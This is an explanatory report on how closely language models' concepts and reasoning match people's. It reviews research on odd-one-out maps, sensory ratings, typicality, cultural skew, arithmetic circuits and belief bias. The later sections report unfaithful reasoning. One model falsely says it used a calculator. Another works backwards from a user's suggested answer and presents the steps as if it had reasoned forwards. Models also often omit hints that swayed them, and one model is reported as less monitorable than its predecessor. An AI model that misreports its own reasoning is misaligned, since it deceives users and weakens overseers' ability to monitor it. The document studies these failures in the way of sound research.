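To make a convincing case, researchers would need to find the same internal pattern reliably in many contexts and show that the model uses it. Pierucci and colleagues propose changing the pattern and comparing the effects with those of random changes of the same size, using data that wasn't used to find the pattern. Showing that no human concept fits is harder, because researchers may not have thought of the right description and have mostly looked for concepts they already have. The case would be stronger if different methods kept producing different descriptions while the pattern and its effects stayed the same.

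Even this would not show that the model's words express the concept. People also use distinctions that their words do not express. The brain works out where a sound came from partly by detecting that it reached one ear less than a thousandth of a second before the other. Someone who says "The noise came from the left" relies on this difference but is not talking about it. An unfamiliar pattern might likewise help determine when a model writes "high risk" without being what those words mean in its output.

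To show that the pattern was part of the meaning, researchers would have to examine how the model used the words more generally, including what it inferred from them and what led it to withdraw them. Suppose the bank's system ignored Lucie's repayments, withdrew "high risk" only when the unfamiliar pattern was absent, and drew conclusions that made sense only if the words referred to that pattern. The bank would then have good reason to think that "high risk" did not refer to her chances of repaying the loan.

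## How closely models' concepts match people's

Researchers usually compare models with people by giving both the same small task many times, such as picking the odd one out of three objects or rating how strongly a word suggests a smell. They then check how well the answers agree. Agreement ranges from close to very slight. Much of this variation comes from the tasks, because sorting objects, rating words and listing whatever comes to mind draw on different parts of what a person knows.

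### How odd-one-out choices become a map

*VICE* (2022) presents a method for analysing people's choices when they pick the odd one out of three objects. Its example uses a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo, perhaps because it is the only living thing, has in effect judged that the suit and the car are the most similar pair.

When people choose which two of three objects go together, the third object affects whether they pair the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together when the third object is a table because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead. Many choices involving milk therefore show what it resembles when it is compared with different objects.

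An algorithm turns the choices into a map by giving each object a position, which is a list of numbers. It uses the positions to predict people's choices, then adjusts the positions to make the actual choices more probable. In a common version, each pair has a similarity score s, and the probability of choosing a pair is e^s for that pair divided by the sum of e^s for all three pairs. If the scores are 3 for the suit and the car, 1 for the suit and the flamingo, and 0 for the flamingo and the car, the probability of pairing the suit with the car is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 1), or about 84%. If people choose that pair more often than predicted, the algorithm moves the suit and the car closer together.

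Researchers don't have to ask about every possible triplet, because distances on the map constrain each other. If a seal is close to a walrus and the walrus is far from a banjo, the seal must be fairly far from the banjo too. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) calculated that mapping 128 objects with 30 numbers each required about 128 × 30 × log₂ 128, or 26,880, choices, far fewer than the 341,376 possible triplets.

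People often disagree about which of three items is the odd one out, so no model could predict every answer. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from them that the best possible predictor would be right about 67% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so a model's score should be compared with both figures.

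### Everyday objects

The largest comparison of this kind used THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects that people can name and photograph. More than 12,000 people had made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about them. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected the same number from language models, including some that accept images. The resulting maps had 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and objects of the same kind tended to cluster, as they do on maps made from human choices. The objects' positions on the maps also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object concepts share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them.

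Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined a model's internal activity instead of asking it to choose. They used LLaMA3-70B, an open model that had only been pretrained. They gave it example descriptions with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and it had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. They treated the network's activity at the point where it had to supply the word as its representation of the concept, and measured how similar these representations were to each other.

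The similarities predicted people's odd-one-out choices 52.4% of the time, a little over half of the way from guessing to the researchers' estimated ceiling of 67.7%. Word vectors from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, predicted 43.5% of the choices. The model did much better at broader distinctions. Its representations placed 91% of objects in the right general category, such as animals or food. They also predicted how people rated objects on particular scales, such as the speed of animals, with a typical correlation of 0.82. They were worst at predicting ratings of how clothing relates to age.

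In the odd-one-out task, the model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. People had seen photographs, but the model had only text, and descriptions of objects often leave out their colour. This does not conflict with Marjieh's finding about GPT-4 and colour, because the numerical codes in that test contain information about how the colours are related.

The kind of training a model receives also seems to affect how closely its concepts match people's. Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 choices from each of 77 open models, made a map from each set, and rotated and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than those that were not, while size had little influence. The difference between the two groups may not be entirely conceptual, because a model that has only been pretrained may not answer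 the question at all, and its map will then partly reflect a failure to do the task.

The evidence on images is also mixed. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that, in Du's study, models that accept images agreed with people more often than models that don't. Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images made little difference. Their comparison covers many more models, but none with more than 42 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

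A match on one task may not carry over to another. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a map made from GPT-3's triplet choices accounted for 80% of the variation in distances on a map made from people's triplet choices, but 69% on a map made from people's ratings of pairs. The paper's main claim is that people's answers to different tasks fit a single structure, while models' answers do not. GPT-3 is now very old, but more recent comparisons have also found large differences between tasks.

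### Smell, touch and movement

Word ratings show more directly which parts of a concept models recover. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words and compared the answers with two published collections of human ratings. The Glasgow Norms cover seven qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. The Lancaster Norms cover six senses, including awareness of one's own body, and actions with five body parts. For example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling or through actions of the torso.

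For each quality, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of qualities for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Not tied to senses or movement | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
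| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

When rating words for some qualities, such as pleasantness, GPT-4 agreed with individuals more closely than they agreed with one another. This may be because a model that has learned from many writers gives answers near the average. Individual ratings include personal quirks, so anyone's ratings tend to be closer to the average than to another individual's. GPT-4 therefore need not have understood the words better than people did, and a model could match people in general without having quite the concepts of any one person.

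Xu, Peng and colleagues also compared concepts on several qualities at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. On this measure, the two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on sensory qualities as on non-sensory ones, but much worse on movement. The two Google models already did much worse on sensory qualities than on non-sensory ones. The researchers suggest that people may write less about movement, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

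Images may explain part of the difference between models. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text only. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities most associated with vision, and that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. But developers changed many other things between these models and have published few details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

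In a commentary on this work, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory information language already contains. Other results suggest that models can acquire more of this information than their first answers show. In a study by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' ratings. That training still consisted of words and numbers, so the models received no sensory input such as smells.

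Tests with images also give mixed results. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that accept images to judge how similar pairs of natural objects were. The dimensions recovered from these judgments corresponded strongly to those people use. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, by contrast, GPT-4o and people gave the same answer on 47% of triplets of materials, where guessing would give 33%. It is hard to judge how poor this result is without an estimate of how often people agree with one another about those materials.

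A model that differs from people on sensory features may also still have a human concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare the gaps they found with research on people born blind, who learn about colour mainly by inference and differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about it. We would not normally say that a blind speaker means something else by "red". The speaker defers to other people about which things are red and draws many of the same inferences from the word. If that is enough for a person to share the concept, a model that cannot correctly rate a flower's smell might still share the concept of a flower in those two ways.

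### Typical and untypical members

A robin and a penguin are both birds, but most people consider the robin more typical. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s because they show that people's categories have an internal structure as well as a boundary. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares three classic sets of human judgements, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the vectors in more than 40 open models.

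To test whether the models' category boundaries matched people's, researchers used an algorithm to group the models' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT, a much smaller and older model that learns to fill in missing words, reached 0.60, so larger models did not always match better.

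One test of typicality measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird". If a model represented typicality as people do, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most models that write text by predicting the next word, and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that best separated the categories matched people's ratings even less well than the input vectors did.

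Shani and colleagues explain the gap as a difference in how models and people trade compression against meaning. They gave each way of grouping items a cost:

cost = bits needed to identify the group + β × average squared distance from the group's centre

With groups of equal size, the first term is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. For eight animals, two groups of four give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits. The second term is larger when the items in a group are far apart, and β sets its weight. The models' clusters always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards efficient compression, while people keep categories that look inefficient but may support flexible reasoning.

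The finding about cost is less surprising than it sounds, because the algorithm that made the models' clusters reduces the squared distance within each cluster, which is also the second part of the cost. People formed their categories for many purposes, so there is no reason to expect those categories to do well on a measure that favours tight clusters. The weak result on typicality does not depend on this measure, but it does depend on the distance between two vectors, and a network could store typicality elsewhere. When asked, a model might use information from several layers to judge that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method needs access to a model's internal vectors.

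### Abstract concepts in recent models

Most of this research concerns objects, and much of it uses models that developers have since replaced. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". They first asked the models to list any properties or situations a word brought to mind, using instructions from earlier experiments with people. A person given the word "art" might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

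In the main experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 words. Another model then sorted the properties into four types: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each type, the researchers checked whether the words that led people to list many properties of that type also led the model to do so. No model's average correlation with people was above 0.37, whereas the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and types, the highest correlation for a model was about 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. Larger models did no better, and the frontier models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

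The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties related to emotion. They mentioned the senses about as often as people did, but often for different words. Errors in sorting the answers do not explain these differences, because the results changed very little when people sorted three models' answers.

The human ceiling may make the gap look larger than it is, because it compares one large group with another, and individual differences mostly cancel out in a group. A model's score averages ten runs of one system. A single person who did the task ten times would probably not match a group at 0.97 either, because that person might always think of the same courtroom on hearing "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues do not report how well an individual matches the group. On the other hand, a model trained on text by millions of people has a better chance than any individual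 to learn what most of them would mention.

The same models did much better when the researchers told them which qualities to consider. The models rated how strongly each of 751 nouns related to 14 qualities, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models tended to do better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but do not use it as people do when they answer freely.

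Another explanation is that the models learned a particular way of answering during post-training. Someone who asks an assistant about justice usually wants to hear about laws and fairness, not physical sensations. The lists may therefore reflect the Assistant character's manner as well as its concepts. Comparing each model with its version from before post-training would help separate the two.

### Whose concepts the models match

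A close match in these studies shows that a model resembles the participants, who are a small part of humanity and may differ from people elsewhere. THINGS consists of objects with English names, and researchers collected the human choices online, at first through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The Glasgow and Lancaster ratings are of English words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say they still need to study differences between languages, and Ciaccio and Rinaldi suggest that culture and writing systems could affect how much sensory experience a concept includes.

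Translation could have distorted one result in the opposite direction, making the mismatch look larger than it is. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models English translations of 293 abstract words from a German study, while the human answers were about the original German words. Some of the mismatch could come from words such as *Heimat*, which has no exact English equivalent. But the second experiment found a gap of similar size without these words, so translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

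Research on the internal activity of models suggests that they share concepts across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three, while other features determined the language of the answer. They also found signs that English was the default. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2 models translate words between non-English languages, such as French to Chinese. When they converted the activity of the middle layers directly into words, they often got the English word before the Chinese one appeared in later layers.

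These results could mean that the models use concepts common to speakers of all three languages, or that they fit the other languages to English concepts. Testing words such as "small" cannot show which explanation is right, because the languages hardly differ on them. Colour words are a better test. GPT-4's use of the two Russian words for blue shows that a model can learn a distinction English does not require, though English may still affect where the model puts the boundary between the two blues.

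Atari and colleagues found more direct evidence of a cultural skew in *Which Humans?* (2023), where they compared GPT's answers to a values survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of about −0.70. They also used a task much like the odd-one-out test, in which people pair two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and a beard. Some people pair the hair with the beard because they are the same kind of thing, while others pair it with the shampoo because they are used together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in Western countries, who tend to pair things by kind.

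Two people who disagree about divorce may have the same concept of it, so a difference in values is not necessarily a difference in concepts. The triplet result is more relevant because it concerns how people group things. It does not mean that the model has non-human concepts, since many people group things the same way. But a researcher would find a closer match by comparing the model only with Western participants than by comparing it with people elsewhere. The skew may be different in newer models or with prompts in other languages.

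### What a match can show

The comparisons also measure different ways of sharing a concept.

| Comparison | What the researchers compared | Sense of sharing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues; Studdiford and colleagues | Choices among three objects | Sorting cases together |
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Internal activity with people's choices, categories and ratings | Similar internal representations, tested through sorting |
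| Xu, Peng and colleagues | Ratings of words | A few of the inferences people draw |
| Shani and colleagues | Internal vectors with human categories and typicality | Similar internal representations |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Listed properties and ratings | Inferences and associations |

None of them tests whether the words refer to the same things. People on Putnam's planet, which has a substitute for water, would put "water" next to "milk" on a map just as we do. Ratings also test inference only partially. Someone may know that people associate seals with water without being able to work out what follows if a harbour freezes.

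Even for sorting and inference, a match may show only that a model knows how people judge. Xu, Peng and colleagues asked models how arousing "human beings think each word is", not how arousing the models themselves found it. Similarly, a historian could say which illnesses medieval doctors would have grouped together as caused by too much bile, and get nearly all of them right. She has the doctors' concept in the sense that she can apply it, but she would not use it in her own medical reasoning or to treat anyone.

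This distinction is harder to draw for a model, which has no obvious reasoning of its own to compare with its account of human opinion. A test would need tasks that do not mention people's judgements, to show whether the same distinctions still affect the answers. The free lists in the study by Chlapanis and colleagues are closer to such tasks than the ratings are, and the models matched people much less well on the lists. This is some evidence that models contain more information about human associations than they use. But the similarity to people does not depend entirely on how a question is worded. Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave the model descriptions of objects without asking it to imitate anyone's judgement, and its internal activity still separated animals from food and fast animals from slow ones.

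Doubts about giving models exams designed for people also apply to these tasks. Sean Trott raises them in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a symposium paper by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues. A person who says that a suit is more like a car than like a flamingo has probably thought about the objects, but a model might rely on which words tend to occur in similar sentences. Trott notes that researchers disagree about when a test designed for people is valid for a model, and have no strong theory to settle the question.

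The choice of test items also favours a match. Every object in THINGS has a common English name, and the categories and rating scales are ones that people already use. If a model had a concept that grouped seals with certain legal contracts, these studies would not reveal it, because the model could still group seals with walruses when asked about animals. High scores therefore support the claim that models have many human concepts, but they provide almost no evidence about whether models also have non-human ones.

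A high correlation can also hide a systematic difference. Suppose people rate the smell of four things at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them at 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4. The correlation is perfect, although the model rates all four nearly the same. An average can hide a cluster of errors. A model that agreed with people on 95 out of 100 objects would score well even if all five mistakes involved things people recognise by touch. Anyone who wanted the model to control a robot's hand would care more about those five mistakes than about the score. In the same symposium paper, Anna Ivanova reports that language models have consistent gaps in physical and spatial knowledge, so such clusters are a real possibility.

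Even when a model's internal arrangement of concepts resembles people's, the resemblance also does not show that the model uses that arrangement. Philosophers have proposed conditions for a state to represent something, and Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* includes among them that the state affects what the system does. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when a model writes normally, it may not use the representations they found.

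Chlapanis and colleagues partly tested whether models use such representations. They searched smaller open models from Google's Gemma family for features that tracked people's ratings of qualities such as sensory experience and social content. When they strengthened a feature, the model listed more properties of the corresponding type. So at least some of the information that matches human concepts can change what a model writes, even though the models do not ordinarily use it as people do.

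## Whether models reason as their words suggest

Even if a model's concepts closely matched people's, it could combine them in steps no person would take and then describe its reasoning in the words a person would use. Arithmetic is a good place to look for such a mismatch because there are several ways to do the same sum, and researchers know what each involves.

### How models add

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced which features influenced which others and found two parallel paths to the answer. One path estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The network then combined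 the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance, so it developed its own method, and nothing in training forced that method to match the explanation.

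The method is unusual, but it uses ordinary concepts, because each part can be described in familiar terms. People also memorise the sums of single digits, and a shopper might guess that a bill comes to a little over 90 and then check the last digit. The network also applies the method in some surprising places. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the network had to predict the publication year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A person writing the citation would probably look up the year and not think of it as a sum.

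The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, even for short questions, so the researchers may have missed something. But the experiment on the citation shows that the last-digit path affects what the model writes.

In a second example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle, even though its representations of the months form one, like the hours on a clock face. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

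The model doesn't add 8 and 6 as a person would, either. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same research, explains that the network represents a number by its remainders when divided by several other numbers, and adds the remainders for each divisor separately.

| | Remainder after dividing by 2 | By 5 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
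| Sum | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers that fit the bottom row are 4, 14, 24 and so on, and remainders for larger divisors narrow these to 14. Goodfire notes that this is a common mathematical technique, though it may look alien. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also found that three mid-sized models add by rotating numbers around a spiral.

The model therefore has a humanlike map of the months but does not seem to use it to do the addition. Feucht and colleagues could not find the circle for the answer at the layer where the model combined August with six. The circle appeared only in later layers.

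### How people explain their own choices

People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

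In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent they thought of. The pairs were meant to make particular answers, such as "Tide", more likely. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

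Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by observing the actual cause. A third experiment supports this. Students read a distressing passage from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the passage, but most of the students who read it said it had made the passage more moving. The other students predicted much the same effect when they saw the description afterwards, so the first group seem to have been guessing too.

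This resembles Anthropic's explanation of the sum. In both cases, the speaker gives an account that would be plausible for people in general but may or may not be right for the particular instance.

The comparison has limits. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection: the stocking study tested whether people knew what had caused their decision process, but introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared how the stockings felt without knowing why the last pair seemed nicest. If this objection is right, the model's mistake was worse than the shoppers', because the model misdescribed the steps it took, while people who say they carried the 1 usually did.

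*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people can also know what information they used without knowing how it led to their decision. Models can be accurate about how information leads to their decisions. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned priorities, such as those of a flat-hunter who cares twice as much about light as about quiet. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each consideration. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50, and further training on examples of accurate reports raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.75. The trained models were about as accurate as people in comparable studies.

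Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually prefer. But the models still may not have been observing their own decisions, because training could have stored the weights as facts about themselves. In the same way, a man may know that he puts too much salt in soup only because his family told him.

### Reasoning errors that models share with people

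If models learned to reason from human writing, we would expect them to make some human mistakes. The best-studied example is belief bias, the tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable, whether or not it follows. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported this bias in early models on three kinds of logic problem.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives examples of arguments in which logic and belief conflict. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow.

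Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on such arguments, with equal numbers of true and false conclusions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, one of the ten, judged validity correctly.

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
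| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, a false conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39 percentage points, and a true conclusion lowered its accuracy on invalid ones by about 31. The bias is measured as the average of these two gaps, about 35 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the bias fell to about 10 points. In another model, Qwen3-14B, written reasoning reduced the bias from 21 points to almost zero.

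To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity when a model was about to answer "invalid" from the average when it was about to answer "valid" to get a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The direction for validity was much more similar to the direction for truth than to directions for unrelated distinctions, such as harmful and harmless. Adding the direction for truth to a model's activity could change its answer about validity, and the bias tended to be greater in models whose two directions were more similar.

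People and models can therefore make the same error for different reasons. The most influential explanation of belief bias in people is that a fast, intuitive way of thinking gets ahead of a slower, deliberate one. In the models, two representations overlap. This could partly be a fault in their concept of validity, but they seem to distinguish validity from truth and not always apply the distinction when they answer at once. The models improved when they wrote out their reasoning. A student who thought that "valid" meant "true" would make the same mistakes but would not improve much that way.

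Poddar and colleagues found the bias in 12 of 14 models. It was under two percentage points in the most capable models and reached 46.9 in one of the weaker ones. The larger figures may overstate the effect, because the researchers counted conclusions about invented things such as "blargs" as unbelievable. As a result, most of the arguments in which logic and belief conflicted were valid, and most of those in which they agreed were invalid. Based on the published totals, a model that rejected every argument would appear to have a bias of about 52 points, even if it had no beliefs about the conclusions.

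Poddar and colleagues also conclude that models judge logical form better than plausibility, which they describe as the opposite of the human pattern. But they asked the models only whether each conclusion followed, then scored the same answers as if they had asked whether it was believable. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score only about 50% on plausibility. Their finding that the most capable models show little belief bias is more useful, because it suggests that models can become less like people as their reasoning improves.

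### Errors that people would not make

Llama makes a less familiar kind of error with months. When asked to add up to 12 months, it was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when the count ran past the end of the year, as in "two months after December". A person who could work out two months after March but not two months after December would be very unusual.

The network's internal activity also shows where the error arises. Llama answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, although the sum is only 10 + 20. Feucht and colleagues took the activity from month questions the model had got wrong and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. The model then produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in many cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. It was also surprisingly bad at finding the remainder after dividing by 12 when asked directly,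 which is the step that converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues did not give people the same questions, and Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. Larger assistants have also made mistakes that few adults would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A model could make any of these errors without having a non-human concept. Llama can count months and name them, but it goes wrong in a step between the two that a person would not need to take in that form.

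### Why written steps can do real work

A language model has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token it writes. At each layer, it can use results that lower layers reached at earlier tokens. But in the usual design, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token. The model may therefore run out of layers on a problem that needs fifty steps, each depending on the one before. If it writes down the result of each step, the next pass can start from that result.

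For example, a model asked which month comes six months after August could write that August is month 8, that 8 + 6 is 14, that 14 − 12 is 2, and that month 2 is February. It would then have a full pass through its layers for each step, instead of having to do the addition and the conversion in a single pass.

This makes a chain of thought different from a person thinking aloud. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), who reviewed 94 studies and found that simply voicing their thoughts while working did not, on average, change people's accuracy. People can apparently carry out the steps without saying them, but a model may be unable to. Rothschild thinks that natural language makes general reasoning manageable for a machine, and he added in 2026 that the arrival of reasoning models supports his view.

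Better answers after written reasoning, as in the experiment on belief bias, are some evidence that the writing helps the model, but they do not show that the model reasons as the text describes. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small networks to solve two artificial problems by first writing a row of dots. The networks could not solve them if they had to answer immediately. The dots had no meaning, but each one let the network do more computation before answering. The networks needed special training to use the dots, so the result does not show that ordinary models treat their written reasoning as filler.

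A more direct test is to change a model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer after someone has put a mistake in the third step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models in these experiments could still reach the right answer. One would expect this for easy questions, which a model can answer without writing out any reasoning.

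### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. It can have one property without the other. A surgeon's hurried notes may record exactly what she did in a form nobody else can read, and a politician's memoir may be easy to read but misleading.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation in one case and apparently did not in another, though both explanations were equally readable. When asked for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would first find the square root of 64, and researchers found features for that step inside the network. When asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out without help, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign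 that it had calculated the cosine in any other way.

In another version of the question, the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to find a cosine that would fit, and then presented the steps in the usual order. Suppressing the features for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. People's written reasoning can be unfaithful in the same way, as when students look up an answer at the back of the book and sometimes write steps to fit it.

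Written reasoning can also be accurate but leave out something important. *Lie to Me* describes earlier research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can detect what matters about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

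### How often models mention what influenced them

Tracing a single calculation takes hours of work, so most studies of faithfulness rely on behaviour. Researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer to the one the hint suggests. If it does, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In an early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models followed superficial cues in the prompt and then gave unrelated reasons for their answers.

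In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used this method on models trained to reason at length. The six types of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and an answer hidden in data attached to the question. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

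This failure differs from that of the shoppers who did not mention position. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence correctly when it was easy to notice and a plausible cause of what they did. A professor's opinion is both, so their theory predicts that a person would often mention it. A person might still leave it out, for example to seem to have solved the problem alone. Post-training could have a similar effect on a model if it rewarded answers that looked like independent work, but the figures do not show whether this happened.

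The rates also do not mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. A chain of thought that left out the hint might still have included considerations that affected the answer. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could follow a hint without any written steps. This makes the result less informative about problems that a model can solve only by writing out its working.

Models can reason unfaithfully even without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also says yes when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument probably justifies an answer that the model favoured for some other reason. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not fully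 faithful. All these models are now old, and current ones may have different rates of unfaithful reasoning.

### Mixed languages and unreadable passages

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained network that it had trained further on tasks a program can check, without first showing it examples of good written reasoning. This training mostly rewarded right answers. The model became much better at mathematics, but its written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, such as English and Chinese.

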